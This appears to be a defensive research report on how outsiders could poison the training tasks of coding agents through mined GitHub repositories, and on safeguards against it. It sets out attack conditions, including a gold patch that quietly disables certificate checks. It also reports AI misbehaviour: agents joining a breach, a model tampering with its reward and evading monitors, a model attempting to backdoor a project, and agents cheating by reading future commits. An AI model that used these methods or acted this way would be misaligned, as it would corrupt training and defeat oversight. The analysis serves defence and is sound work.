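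The deception also worked on language models. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a particular free tool, both recommended the same malicious repository first. Claude Code refused to recommend a different malicious repository in some runs, but in another it passed along the installation instructions. Some mining pipelines also rely on a model to interpret READMEs. Scale-SWE, for example, does this to screen projects, although it asks the model a different question than Island did.

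One FakeGit repository copied a project that had more than 67,000 stars, and the copy collected 63 stars of its own. That would satisfy OpenSWE's minimum of five stars but not the 100 that SWE-Bench++ requires. It isn't clear whether the operators bought the stars, faked them, or deceived real users into giving them. A group that controls 6,600 accounts could in principle give one of its own projects well over 500 stars, Scale-SWE's threshold, unless GitHub noticed. FakeGit's repositories existed to deliver malware, and stars alone would not turn one into a training task, because a pipeline would also need a merged fix with working tests.

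Malicious code can also remain public for a long time. The Miasma worm, which steals credentials, spread through public GitHub repositories in June 2026. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that eight days after the worm appeared, 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts still carried it, on 665 branches. Almost all the repositories cleaned by then had a security team. Kaspersky's *Malicious code on GitHub* describes an older campaign, GitVenom, whose earliest fake repository was about two years old when the company found it. Pipelines that mine repositories draw heavily on small projects without security teams, and some collect pull requests from several years at once.

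Attackers sometimes remove malicious code within minutes of adding it. A Russian-language news report, *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), describes a campaign from 10 to 12 November in which attackers added malicious code to 8,093 repositories. In one documented case they removed it after four minutes, and in another project after about 50 seconds. Anyone who later checked the current files of those projects would have found nothing wrong, but a copy made while the code was present would still contain it.

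Commit records can also mislead. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) describes a campaign that researchers link to North Korea. Its malware uses an infected developer's access to rewrite the developer's existing commits while keeping the original author, message and date. Someone checking who wrote a task's tests might therefore find an innocent person's name. But a rewritten commit gets a new identifier, so a pipeline that stored the old one could detect the change.

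Some attackers have reached AI companies. In May 2026 GitHub disclosed that intruders had accessed about 3,800 of its internal repositories. *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* (Jacobs, 2026) links the breach to a group called TeamPCP and cites an estimate by the security firm Socket that the group had tampered with more than 500 tools and packages. The group's campaigns affected OpenAI, Mistral AI and Mercor, which is a member of OpenEnv's technical committee. An intruder inside such a company might be able to alter training data directly, unlike an outsider who can only publish material.

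AI agents carried out the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the company that hosts OpenEnv's environments. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and worked with the outside organizations METR and Redwood Research on an assessment of the agents' behavior. METR reported in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked, a goal unrelated to changing what other models learn. But an intruder with write access to the host could replace an environment under its author's name.

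The criminal campaigns show that attackers can publish at scale, impersonate trusted developers and go unnoticed for a while, but not that anyone wants to use these abilities to influence training. The attackers wanted credentials, which they can sell or use at once, whereas a poisoned model would be profitable only later, if at all. Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of likely attackers for this reason, and consider states the most likely.

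There is some evidence that people without a financial motive intend to poison models. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes a campaign that asks website owners to link to corrupted data, including code with subtle logic errors, so that AI crawlers will collect it. Its supporters see it as a response to the threat of advanced AI. They aim to make models worse in general, which is easier than teaching a chosen behavior, and there is no evidence yet that they have affected a model. Future attackers may also include AI models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model spent 34 hours on the attempt.

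### Six conditions

To shape a released coding agent, an outsider's tasks would have to meet six conditions. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | What supports it | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Someone collects the material | Pipelines mine tens of thousands of projects, and anyone can publish on hubs | Whether the largest companies use either source |
| It survives the filters | Audited collections contain many tasks with arbitrary requirements | How often judging models would reject a requirement designed to look reasonable |
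| Training samples it often enough | Simple arithmetic, for a known collection size | How large real training mixes are and how often they repeat a task |
| The model tries the behavior, and the reward strengthens it | Experiments with small models on single-answer problems | Whether this works over dozens of steps in a repository |
| Nobody notices | Poisoned models in experiments kept normal test scores | What companies look for in rollouts and finished models |
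| The behavior lasts | Backdoors survived further clean training in several experiments | Whether it survives distillation and months of varied training |

An attack that requires six conditions can look very unlikely or more likely than not, depending on the probability assigned to each condition. If each had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold 1.6% of the time. At 90% each, they would all hold 53% of the time. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. For example, a test that ties a behavior tightly to the reward teaches it better but is easier to notice.

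The first condition is the easiest to quantify. An outsider who wanted 200 finished tasks, the number of poisoned items in Guo and colleagues' experiments, would need about 13 projects at SWE-Universe's average number of tasks per repository, or 57 at OpenSWE's. At SWE-Universe's yield of 75.9%, the outsider would need about 264 suitable pull requests, assuming planted ones succeeded at the same rate as others.

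Attackers can easily open that many pull requests. The November attackers opened 61,879 from 4,833 stolen accounts to test where those accounts could write. But about 91% were still open when researchers counted them, and most of the published pipelines take only merged ones. Because these were crude probes, they are weak evidence of how often maintainers would accept a useful fix with an odd test. An attacker with a stolen account could also bypass the maintainers. In 1,343 of the repositories where the November attackers placed malicious code, the code appeared under the name of someone other than the owner, such as a collaborator or a bot. When a thief can write to a project, its merge records no longer show that a maintainer approved the changes.

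*Training a misaligned reward seeker* bears on the fourth condition. It describes an "Opus-sized" model (about as big as Anthropic's large Claude models) that its developers trained on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It behaved well in tests that had no clear grader. A modest number of flawed environments can therefore change a large model's behavior. But the developers chose these environments for their flaws, which an outsider couldn't do. The model also learned to pursue reward in general, rather than a specific behavior chosen in advance.

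Whether a poisoned behavior lasts probably depends on the type of behavior. Rando and Tramer found that attackers who controlled as little as 0.001% of the pretraining data could still have a measurable effect after the later stages of training. Clean tasks rarely trigger a backdoor, but a habit that appears everywhere, such as adding an extra line to every patch, would show up in thousands of them. The habit would fade only if it made those tasks harder to pass.

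### Two hundred tasks in a larger collection

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share of the total. Whether that would hold in a much larger training run depends partly on when the developer stops training.

Suppose a developer trains in batches of 256 tasks from a collection that contains 200 poisoned tasks. The expected number of poisoned tasks per batch is 256 × 200 divided by the size of the collection. The two collections below have 21,000 tasks (about as many as SWE-rebench) and 400,000 tasks (about half as many as SWE-Universe).

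| | 21,000 tasks | 400,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| Poisoned tasks per batch | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| Batches without any poisoned task | 9% | 88% |
| Poisoned tasks sampled in 1,000 batches | about 2,440 | 128 |
| Times each poisoned task comes up in 1,000 batches | 12.2 | 0.64 |

If the developer stops after 1,000 batches, training on the larger collection samples poisoned tasks about a nineteenth as often as training on the smaller one, and never reaches about a third of them. If the developer instead goes through each collection once, training samples all 200 poisoned tasks either way, over 82 batches for the smaller collection and about 1,560 for the larger. Exposure therefore depends on the share of poisoned tasks when the number of batches is fixed, and on their number when the number of passes is fixed.

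In reinforcement learning, the model must also try the behavior before training can reinforce it. If it does so in 1% of its rollouts on these tasks, and each task gets eight rollouts, 1,000 batches offer about 188 chances to reinforce the behavior in the smaller collection and 10 in the larger. At 0.1% of rollouts, the figures are 19 and 1. The calculation holds the rate constant, although each success would make the behavior more common. Frequent early successes could therefore matter a great deal, which gives the outsider in the smaller collection an even larger advantage than calculated here.

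The best-known result about the number of poisoned items comes from pretraining, where this difficulty doesn't arise because a model learns from every document it reads, including text it would never have written itself. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size, but 13 billion parameters was the largest size tested. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models picked up malicious behavior from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

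Guo and colleagues' result is closer to the outsider's problem because it involves reinforcement learning, but they tested only small models and at most 13,000 clean examples. Boisvert and colleagues found their sharp threshold in imitation learning, with a single collection size. Nobody has published a test that mixes a fixed number of poisoned repository tasks into hundreds of thousands of clean ones. The claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share is well supported in the settings researchers have tested, but it is a guess for large-scale training of coding agents.

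### What researchers have judged plausible

The only published rating of this route seems to be in Dave Banerjee's October 2025 LessWrong post *Secretly loyal AIs*. He rated the plausibility of ten ways of giving a model a secret loyalty, meaning that it advances a particular person's or group's interests while concealing that it does so. He rated poisoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) "low", the same as poisoning pretraining data. He rated tampering with the written principles behind AI-generated feedback "high", and using automated AI researchers to invent new methods "very high".

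Banerjee gives little support for his low rating. He wrote that an attacker could subvert the training environments and added, "I'm not sure how this would work concretely." Guo and colleagues have since shown one concrete way, in which the attacker makes the harmful behavior a step toward the right answer. The rating also applies to a demanding goal, a secretly loyal model. Banerjee doesn't count a model that merely drops its safety rules when it reads a password, and a model that writes insecure code wouldn't count either unless it did so to serve somebody. An outsider who only wants coding agents to skip a security check has a much less demanding goal.

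Banerjee and Aarne describe outsiders' poisoning of public pretraining data as a "spray and pray" operation, because attackers can't control whether their data survives filtering or has the intended effect. They think an attack on the later stages of training requires an insider, since most of the data for those stages comes from private sources. A footnote allows for exceptions, such as users who manipulate the thumbs-up ratings that companies collect. The footnote doesn't mention tasks mined from GitHub, although the Qwen team and Prime Intellect have both trained models on such tasks.

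They also suspect that companies vet this later data less strictly than pretraining data, because companies expect attacks on public web text and may underestimate the threat from insiders. If companies treat mined tasks as internal data, those tasks might get lighter checks even though outsiders can tamper with their sources. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, set in 2028, intelligence officers steal employees' credentials, use them to study the company's filters, and then fill public repositories with data that will pass those filters.

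In a later post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects company leaders and states to be the most dangerous attackers. He thinks they would wait until AI systems can do AI research, then direct a company's own automated researchers to plant a secret loyalty. He argues that a loyalty planted nine months into a year of training would have to survive the remaining three months. To make it survive, the attacker would need to train the model to resist correction, which an outsider could hardly do through bug fixes.

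Two of Banerjee's reassurances about secret loyalties apply less well to planted tasks. He argues that loyalties wouldn't be correlated across companies, since one attacker is unlikely to penetrate all of them, so models from different companies could check each other. But models trained on the same public collection, such as SWE-rebench, could all pick up the same planted habit. He also thinks auditors can search for loyalties by testing a short list of powerful people and governments, but a planted coding habit might not favor anyone on that list.

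*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, lists foreign powers, company employees, misaligned AI systems and combinations of these as possible attackers. The note, which its author calls rough, doesn't rate training environments as a route for poisoning. It argues that poisoning could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and that audits of a model's behavior could probably catch a secret loyalty today. But the author suspects that frontier companies don't yet keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. If so, a company might struggle to trace a strange behavior to a particular training task.

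*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at ICML 2026, urges technical researchers to prioritize the problem. It points out that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open models in a form that evades tests of the model's behavior. This is in some tension with Forethought's confidence in such audits, though the note and the paper may be referring to different audits. Like most of this literature, the paper is about whether a model could have a secret loyalty, which doesn't settle whether an outsider could give it one.

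The clearest disagreement is over how hard it is to teach a model such a loyalty. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a loyalty that carries over to new situations is probably harder to instill than a simple backdoor, because the model must learn what serving someone's interests means in each case. A commenter strongly disagrees, pointing out that a model already knows who the major political actors are and what they want, so it can adopt a loyalty from a short instruction without any training. On this view, an attacker would only have to teach the model whose side to take.

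The argument is plausible and could also apply to coding, since a model already knows many insecure practices and would need only a reason to use them. Roesner and Kohno's results support it, although their agents could write themselves an instruction, which a model trained on mined tasks can't do. The commenter's point makes the fourth condition more plausible but doesn't affect the other five.

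## Tests of safeguards for scraped and shared tasks

A developer can disrupt an attack while collecting tasks, while scoring attempts, during training or after training. Researchers designed most published safeguards to keep agents from cheating and tested them on accidental flaws. The main exception below is the corrective benchmark that Roesner and Kohno tried on poisoned self-modifying agents, and it left the underlying models unchanged. How well the other safeguards would stop an outside attacker must mostly be inferred from their design.

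### Records, fixed versions and limits at collection

Some collection safeguards are documented practice. Others are only proposals.

| Safeguard | Documented practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Scale-SWE stores each task's repository, owner, pull request and commit | Tamper-proof records of all training data |
| Fixed versions | Mining pipelines start from a named base commit, and Harbor gives each published task a digest | Refusing any task without a fixed version |
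| Limits on supply | The stated criteria for SWE-Universe, Scale-SWE and OpenSWE include none | A cap on tasks from one project or person |
| Review of outsiders' work | Prime Intellect reviews environments it pays for | Review of all reward code before training |

In *One to More, More to One*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also keep provenance records for the tasks they built, about 32,000 of them, from merged pull requests at Alibaba. Each record covers the task's origin and the status of its verifier. Forethought would extend such records to everything a model trains on, so that a company could filter the data before training or use it to guide tests of the finished model. Records don't keep planted tasks out, but a developer who finds one could use its record to list every other task from the same account or project. This works less well when an attacker has stolen an account or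 rewritten commits, because the name in the record may belong to a victim.

Pinning a task to a fixed version keeps out later changes but doesn't help if the task was bad from the start. Storing the built container image also avoids later rebuilds that could download different dependencies.

A cap on tasks per project would make an outsider work harder, but it would also remove many honest tasks. If SWE-Universe accepted at most five tasks from each of its 52,960 repositories, an outsider who wanted 200 planted tasks would need 40 projects instead of about 13, and the collection would shrink from 807,693 tasks to at most 264,800. A cap per author would probably remove fewer honest tasks, but one person can open many accounts. Caps make more sense for pipelines that insert bugs into working code, where a single old test can help verify many tasks.

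For hubs, *envfuzz* (hinanohart, 2026) offers an early-stage tool that runs scripted cheating strategies against an environment before publication and reports a failure if any strategy raises the reward without doing the task. The tool correctly sorted 12 artificial environments, seven exploitable and five sound, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform on real ones. The environment's own author runs it, so an attacker can skip it. Even if a hub ran it on every upload, it might well miss an environment that adds a small bonus for long comments to the reward for a correct answer, because it looks for reward without correct work.

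### Separating the agent from the verifier

Many exploits, like the configuration file that BenchJack added in SWE-bench Verified, work because the agent and the tests share a container. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) start by separating the two. Their software runs the task's reference solution in a disposable container, records which files change, and uses that record to list the files that may leave the agent's workspace. After each attempt, it copies only the listed files into a new sandbox and runs the verifier there.

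The first version of the list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory, so some attacks still get through. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a loop with two roles, both played by a language model. The hacker reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. When it succeeds, the fixer changes the verifier, the workspace or the list of files. The software keeps a repair only if

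- a review finds that it hasn't weakened the checks or changed the task
- stored legitimate solutions, including any usable reference solution, still pass
- a fresh solver that sees only the task's instructions can still complete it.

The hacker then attacks the repaired version, and the cycle repeats for up to 15 rounds. In one astropy task, the hacker first submitted its own tests in place of the real ones. The fixer responded by accepting only the file that the task required the agent to change. Next the hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests relied on, and later it skipped tests or ended them early, with the fixer making another repair after each attack.

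GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, did the hardening on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model not used for the hardening, then attempted each of 102 tasks three times under every condition. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with descriptions of known exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
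|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandboxes only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separation and full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Loop without separation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Separation and loop, without the three checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Separation accounts for more than two-thirds of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1% and does not hinder honest solvers. The three checks on repairs are just as important in practice, because without them honest solvers failed far more often, although the tasks became slightly harder to attack.

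The last column matters more for public tasks than for private ones, since a model may have seen public tests during pretraining. Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts when it could read the verifier. Hardening also worked less well on SETA, a set of automatically generated terminal tasks that resembles training data more closely. It reduced the success rate of attacks without hints from 90.1% to 35.1%, and of honest attempts from 95.3% to 90.3%. Zeng and colleagues used a model to decide which attempts were hacks, and left the effect on training to future work.

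The recorded model calls cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $1.65 on SETA, not counting some of the judging and review. At SETA's rate, hardening a collection as large as SWE-Universe would cost about $1.3 million, which a large AI company could afford.

This kind of hardening could close some planted holes. If an outsider contributed a test because it accepts a shortcut, the hacker might find the shortcut and the fixer might remove it. Hardening offers much less protection against a test that requires extra behavior from honest solvers. Zeng and colleagues limit their scope to exploits by agents and treat deliberate answer leaks by people who submit tasks as a separate threat.

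### Running repaired tests on the gold patch

A model can easily write a wrong test when trying to write a stricter one. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits and ran each test on the gold patch, the reference fix for the task. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the gold patch. Rajan examined six faulty tests that a judging model had endorsed and found a bug in each. One had a wrong import path, and another asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

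A model judged whether each new test blocked the exploit. Running the tests gave a conclusive result for 61 of its positive verdicts and confirmed only 31 of them. In the version of the experiment without the gold-patch check, the model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but execution confirmed only one. The gap is wide, though it comes from a small sample.

Rajan's later pipeline accepts a new test only if the gold patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. It produced verified tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan had confirmed in SWE-smith's training data, and for all nine in Open-SWE-Traces. Running new tests against both patches therefore works well for fixing a known gap in the tests, but a verified test may still miss a different wrong patch.

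It is less clear whether such repairs improve a trained model. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, which strengthened the tests in three collections of repository tasks and reported gains from training. Zhang's small experiment with stricter tests found no clear difference.

### History scrubbing and monitors during training

In early rollouts, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues found agents reading future commits, downloading later versions of the original project and searching public hosting sites for the fix. They responded with a four-layer protocol.

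1. When they build a task, they reject any statement that reveals file paths or code from the fix.
2. Before a rollout, they reset the repository to the base commit. They then remove links to the original project, other branches, later tags, Git's log of old positions and any commits left without a name. In training they keep older tags, because some projects work out their version number from them. If the clean-up fails, the attempt doesn't count.
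3. After the rollout, they take only the agent's source changes, apply them in a fresh sandbox and add the hidden tests there.
4. They scan the complete rollout for attempts to download the answer. A confirmed case scores zero.

The final model scored 86.19% on SWE-bench Pro V2 and 71.78% on SWE-bench Multilingual, 4.57 and 3.89 points above the starting model. These gains come from the whole training method, so they don't show how much the protocol contributed.

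The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports more direct measurements. The team had already removed later commits and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it, but 21.1% of rollouts in its analysis still searched the repository's history. Those rollouts passed 56.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts, which suggests that searching no longer helped. However, Gui found that models tend to search when they are stuck, so harder tasks may explain part of the gap. Only 4.3% of rollouts retrieved a copy of the solution from elsewhere, but 72.3% of those passed.

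The Qwen team added a monitor to reinforcement learning to deal with these remaining shortcuts. It checks each rollout's commands, network use, file access and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as looking up the original pull request. A match lowers the reward for the tokens involved. A reviewing agent periodically reads a sample of new rollouts, and the team adds recurring shortcuts to the list.

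The team tested the trained models on three SWE-bench variants. On average, the share of attempts that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the monitor made the model worse.

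The main weakness of this result is that the same monitor supplied both the training penalty and the final measurement. If a model had learned to cheat in ways missing from the list, the monitor would not have detected it. Regular updates to the list reduce this risk. Rajan cites two studies in which models evaded monitors during reinforcement learning.

Scrubbing leaked gold patches gives some protection against planted tasks. One of the attacker's hardest problems is getting the model to try the behavior at all, and a leaked patch solves this by showing the model what to do. After scrubbing, the model has to produce the behavior by itself.

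The monitor would help less, because an agent that reads the code, fixes the bug and adds an unneeded extra has followed a normal engineering process that the listed patterns would not match. A developer could add patterns for known bad code, such as disabled certificate checks, but would have to decide when such code is legitimate.

Another part of Zhao, Jiang and colleagues' method might even strengthen a planted behavior. After each round of reinforcement learning, they retrain the model on its own successful attempts, aiming for four from each task that it now solves at most once in four tries and one from each task that it always solves. A task with an unstated requirement would tend to fall into the first group, so the model would train on more examples of whatever satisfied the requirement.

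### Testing the finished model

Behavioral testing means giving a trained model many tasks and examining what it does. It works best on habits that appear across all kinds of tasks. If a model added an unwanted feature to 1% of its patches, 300 test tasks would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one example. The patch would pass its tests, so testers would still have to notice the feature. Code scanners would help with familiar security flaws. For anything else, testers could compare the model's behavior with an earlier version's on the same tasks, which doesn't require guessing the attacker's aim.

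Backdoors are much harder to find this way. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a test of 10,000 such prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. The models that Guo and colleagues poisoned had nearly normal safety scores when the trigger was absent.

Forethought suggests that a developer could plant a few triggers of its own, train the model to ignore them, and see whether an unknown trigger also stops working. Testers could also search for one specific bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, or look for unusual activity inside the model when a trigger may be present. Forethought also suggests that companies may need to keep the details of their filters and audits secret so that attackers can't practice against them. These are research directions, and Forethought's note reports no results.

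### Planted requirements inside the gold patch

Most verifier checks treat the gold patch as the correct answer, which works when an honest contributor wrote it. But an outsider who writes both the patch and its tests can put the unwanted behavior in the patch.

Suppose an outsider fixes a download bug in a small project. The fix works, but it also turns off the certificate check, and the new tests fetch a file from a server with an untrusted certificate. The issue never mentions certificates. The table shows how four patches would fare.

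| Patch | Fixes the bug | Skips the certificate check | Passes the tests | Compared with the gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider's gold patch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Identical |
| A careful fix | Yes | No | No | Different |
| A fix that also skips the check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same behavior |
| A fake fix that fools the tests | No | Either | Yes | Different |

Comparing fixes with the gold patch catches the fake fix, but it also makes the careful fix look wrong and the insecure one look right. The task would also meet the pipelines' acceptance condition.

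Repairing the task could make matters worse. Suppose a model notices the insecure code and writes a test that requires a valid certificate. The gold patch fails that test, so Rajan's rule discards it. Zeng and colleagues' loop would also reject the repair, because a usable reference solution has to keep passing. Both rules are sensible because many model-written tests are broken, but a pipeline that discards failing tests unread would also discard correct security tests, the best evidence that something was wrong with the task. Having a person or a second model read the discarded tests that concern security would take little effort.

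Gold patches are not always the best answer, even without an attack. In 15 of the SWE-smith training cases that the reviewer judged harmless, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. This suggests checking patches against the task statement as well as the gold patch.

The Qwen team built a quality judge for this purpose, which explores the task's container and decides whether the tests match the instructions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 75.0 to 81.2 when the judge was also given examples and the gold patch. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left SWE-bench Verified about the same. The filter might well reject the certificate task, since the issue doesn't mention certificates. But the gold patch could mislead the judge by making an extra requirement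 look like part of the intended fix.

Another partial defense is to have a fresh solver attempt the task from its instructions, which shows whether a sound solution passes. Zeng and colleagues use this step only to accept or reject a repair, so a task whose tests were unfair from the start can stay in the collection with its old tests. A developer could instead remove tasks that several capable solvers fail, but the cutoff would matter. The models that Roesner and Kohno tested skipped the certificate check in 4 of 10 attempts, and a solver that passed at that rate would have an 87% chance of passing at least once in four tries.

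### Comparisons, security review and corrective tasks

Developers can also look for a requirement that the gold patch contains in other ways, for example by comparing behavior across many repositories that have no contributors in common. An attack through GRPO has to tie a behavior to success repeatedly, which leaves a pattern in the rollouts.

If two of eight rollouts pass a task, a habit that appears in exactly two rollouts has a 1 in 28 chance of matching the passing ones by luck. Long rollouts contain many habits, so a single match is weak evidence. If the same habit matched the passing rollouts on five such tasks, the chance of coincidence would be about 1 in 17 million. A developer could then check whether the habit is also associated with success in unrelated projects. A planted habit, such as skipping a certificate check, would help on the planted tasks but usually make no difference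 elsewhere.

Zeng and colleagues mention two tools that might help find planted tasks, though neither was built for that purpose. Hodoscope compares distributions of behavior and highlights distinctive patterns for people to review, and Meerkat clusters rollouts and has an agent search them. The comparison would work less well if an outsider used many accounts that seemed unrelated, or chose a bad practice that is already common in honest code.

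Security review of gold patches looks for the harmful code directly. Ordinary scanners should easily catch a disabled certificate check. Subtler changes require judgment, and models may be unreliable at this. Rajan cites a study in which a language model identified malicious patches on SWE-bench Verified with only 55.4% accuracy.

Human review takes too long to apply to every task in the largest collections. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours on a benchmark of 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes per task. That work was general repair rather than security review, but at the same pace, a collection the size of SWE-Universe would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work. A developer could reserve human review for patches that touch logins, encryption, network connections or permissions. This would miss planted habits unrelated to security,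 although those would usually do less harm.

A developer could add corrective tasks, which reward the opposite behavior. For example, a program might pass only if it refuses an untrusted certificate. Roesner and Kohno could write their corrective benchmark because they already knew what the poison was. A developer who didn't know could write tasks for common security mistakes instead. Under GRPO, a corrective task would still teach the model nothing unless some attempts passed and others failed, and these tasks would have no effect on a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in them.

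### The cost of a smaller collection

Stricter checks also remove non-malicious tasks. Zeng and colleagues kept 155 of 241 SETA tasks after dropping those that failed the reference-solution checks or a trial solve. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro V2 has 642 tasks, down from 731. Star thresholds and contributor checks would most often exclude small projects and newcomers, which supply much of the variety in mined collections.

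Filtering out untrusted tasks might reduce training value only modestly. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 6,723 tasks and another on 1,548, with equal numbers from three broad areas of software. On 618 test tasks, the first copy solved 55.50% and the second 55.34%, up from 52.64% before training. The difference between the two is smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. Variety still mattered, since gains in one area often came with losses in another during both runs. The experiment used only one 27-billion-parameter model, and the smaller set was chosen for balance rather than for trustworthy origins, so the results give only a rough idea of how a security filter would affect training.

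Shrinking a collection can also help an outsider. If the cap of five tasks per project cut SWE-Universe to 264,800 tasks, an outsider who had planted five tasks in each of 40 projects would keep all 200, and their share of the collection would rise from about 0.025% to 0.076%. With a fixed number of training batches, the model would train on them about three times as often.
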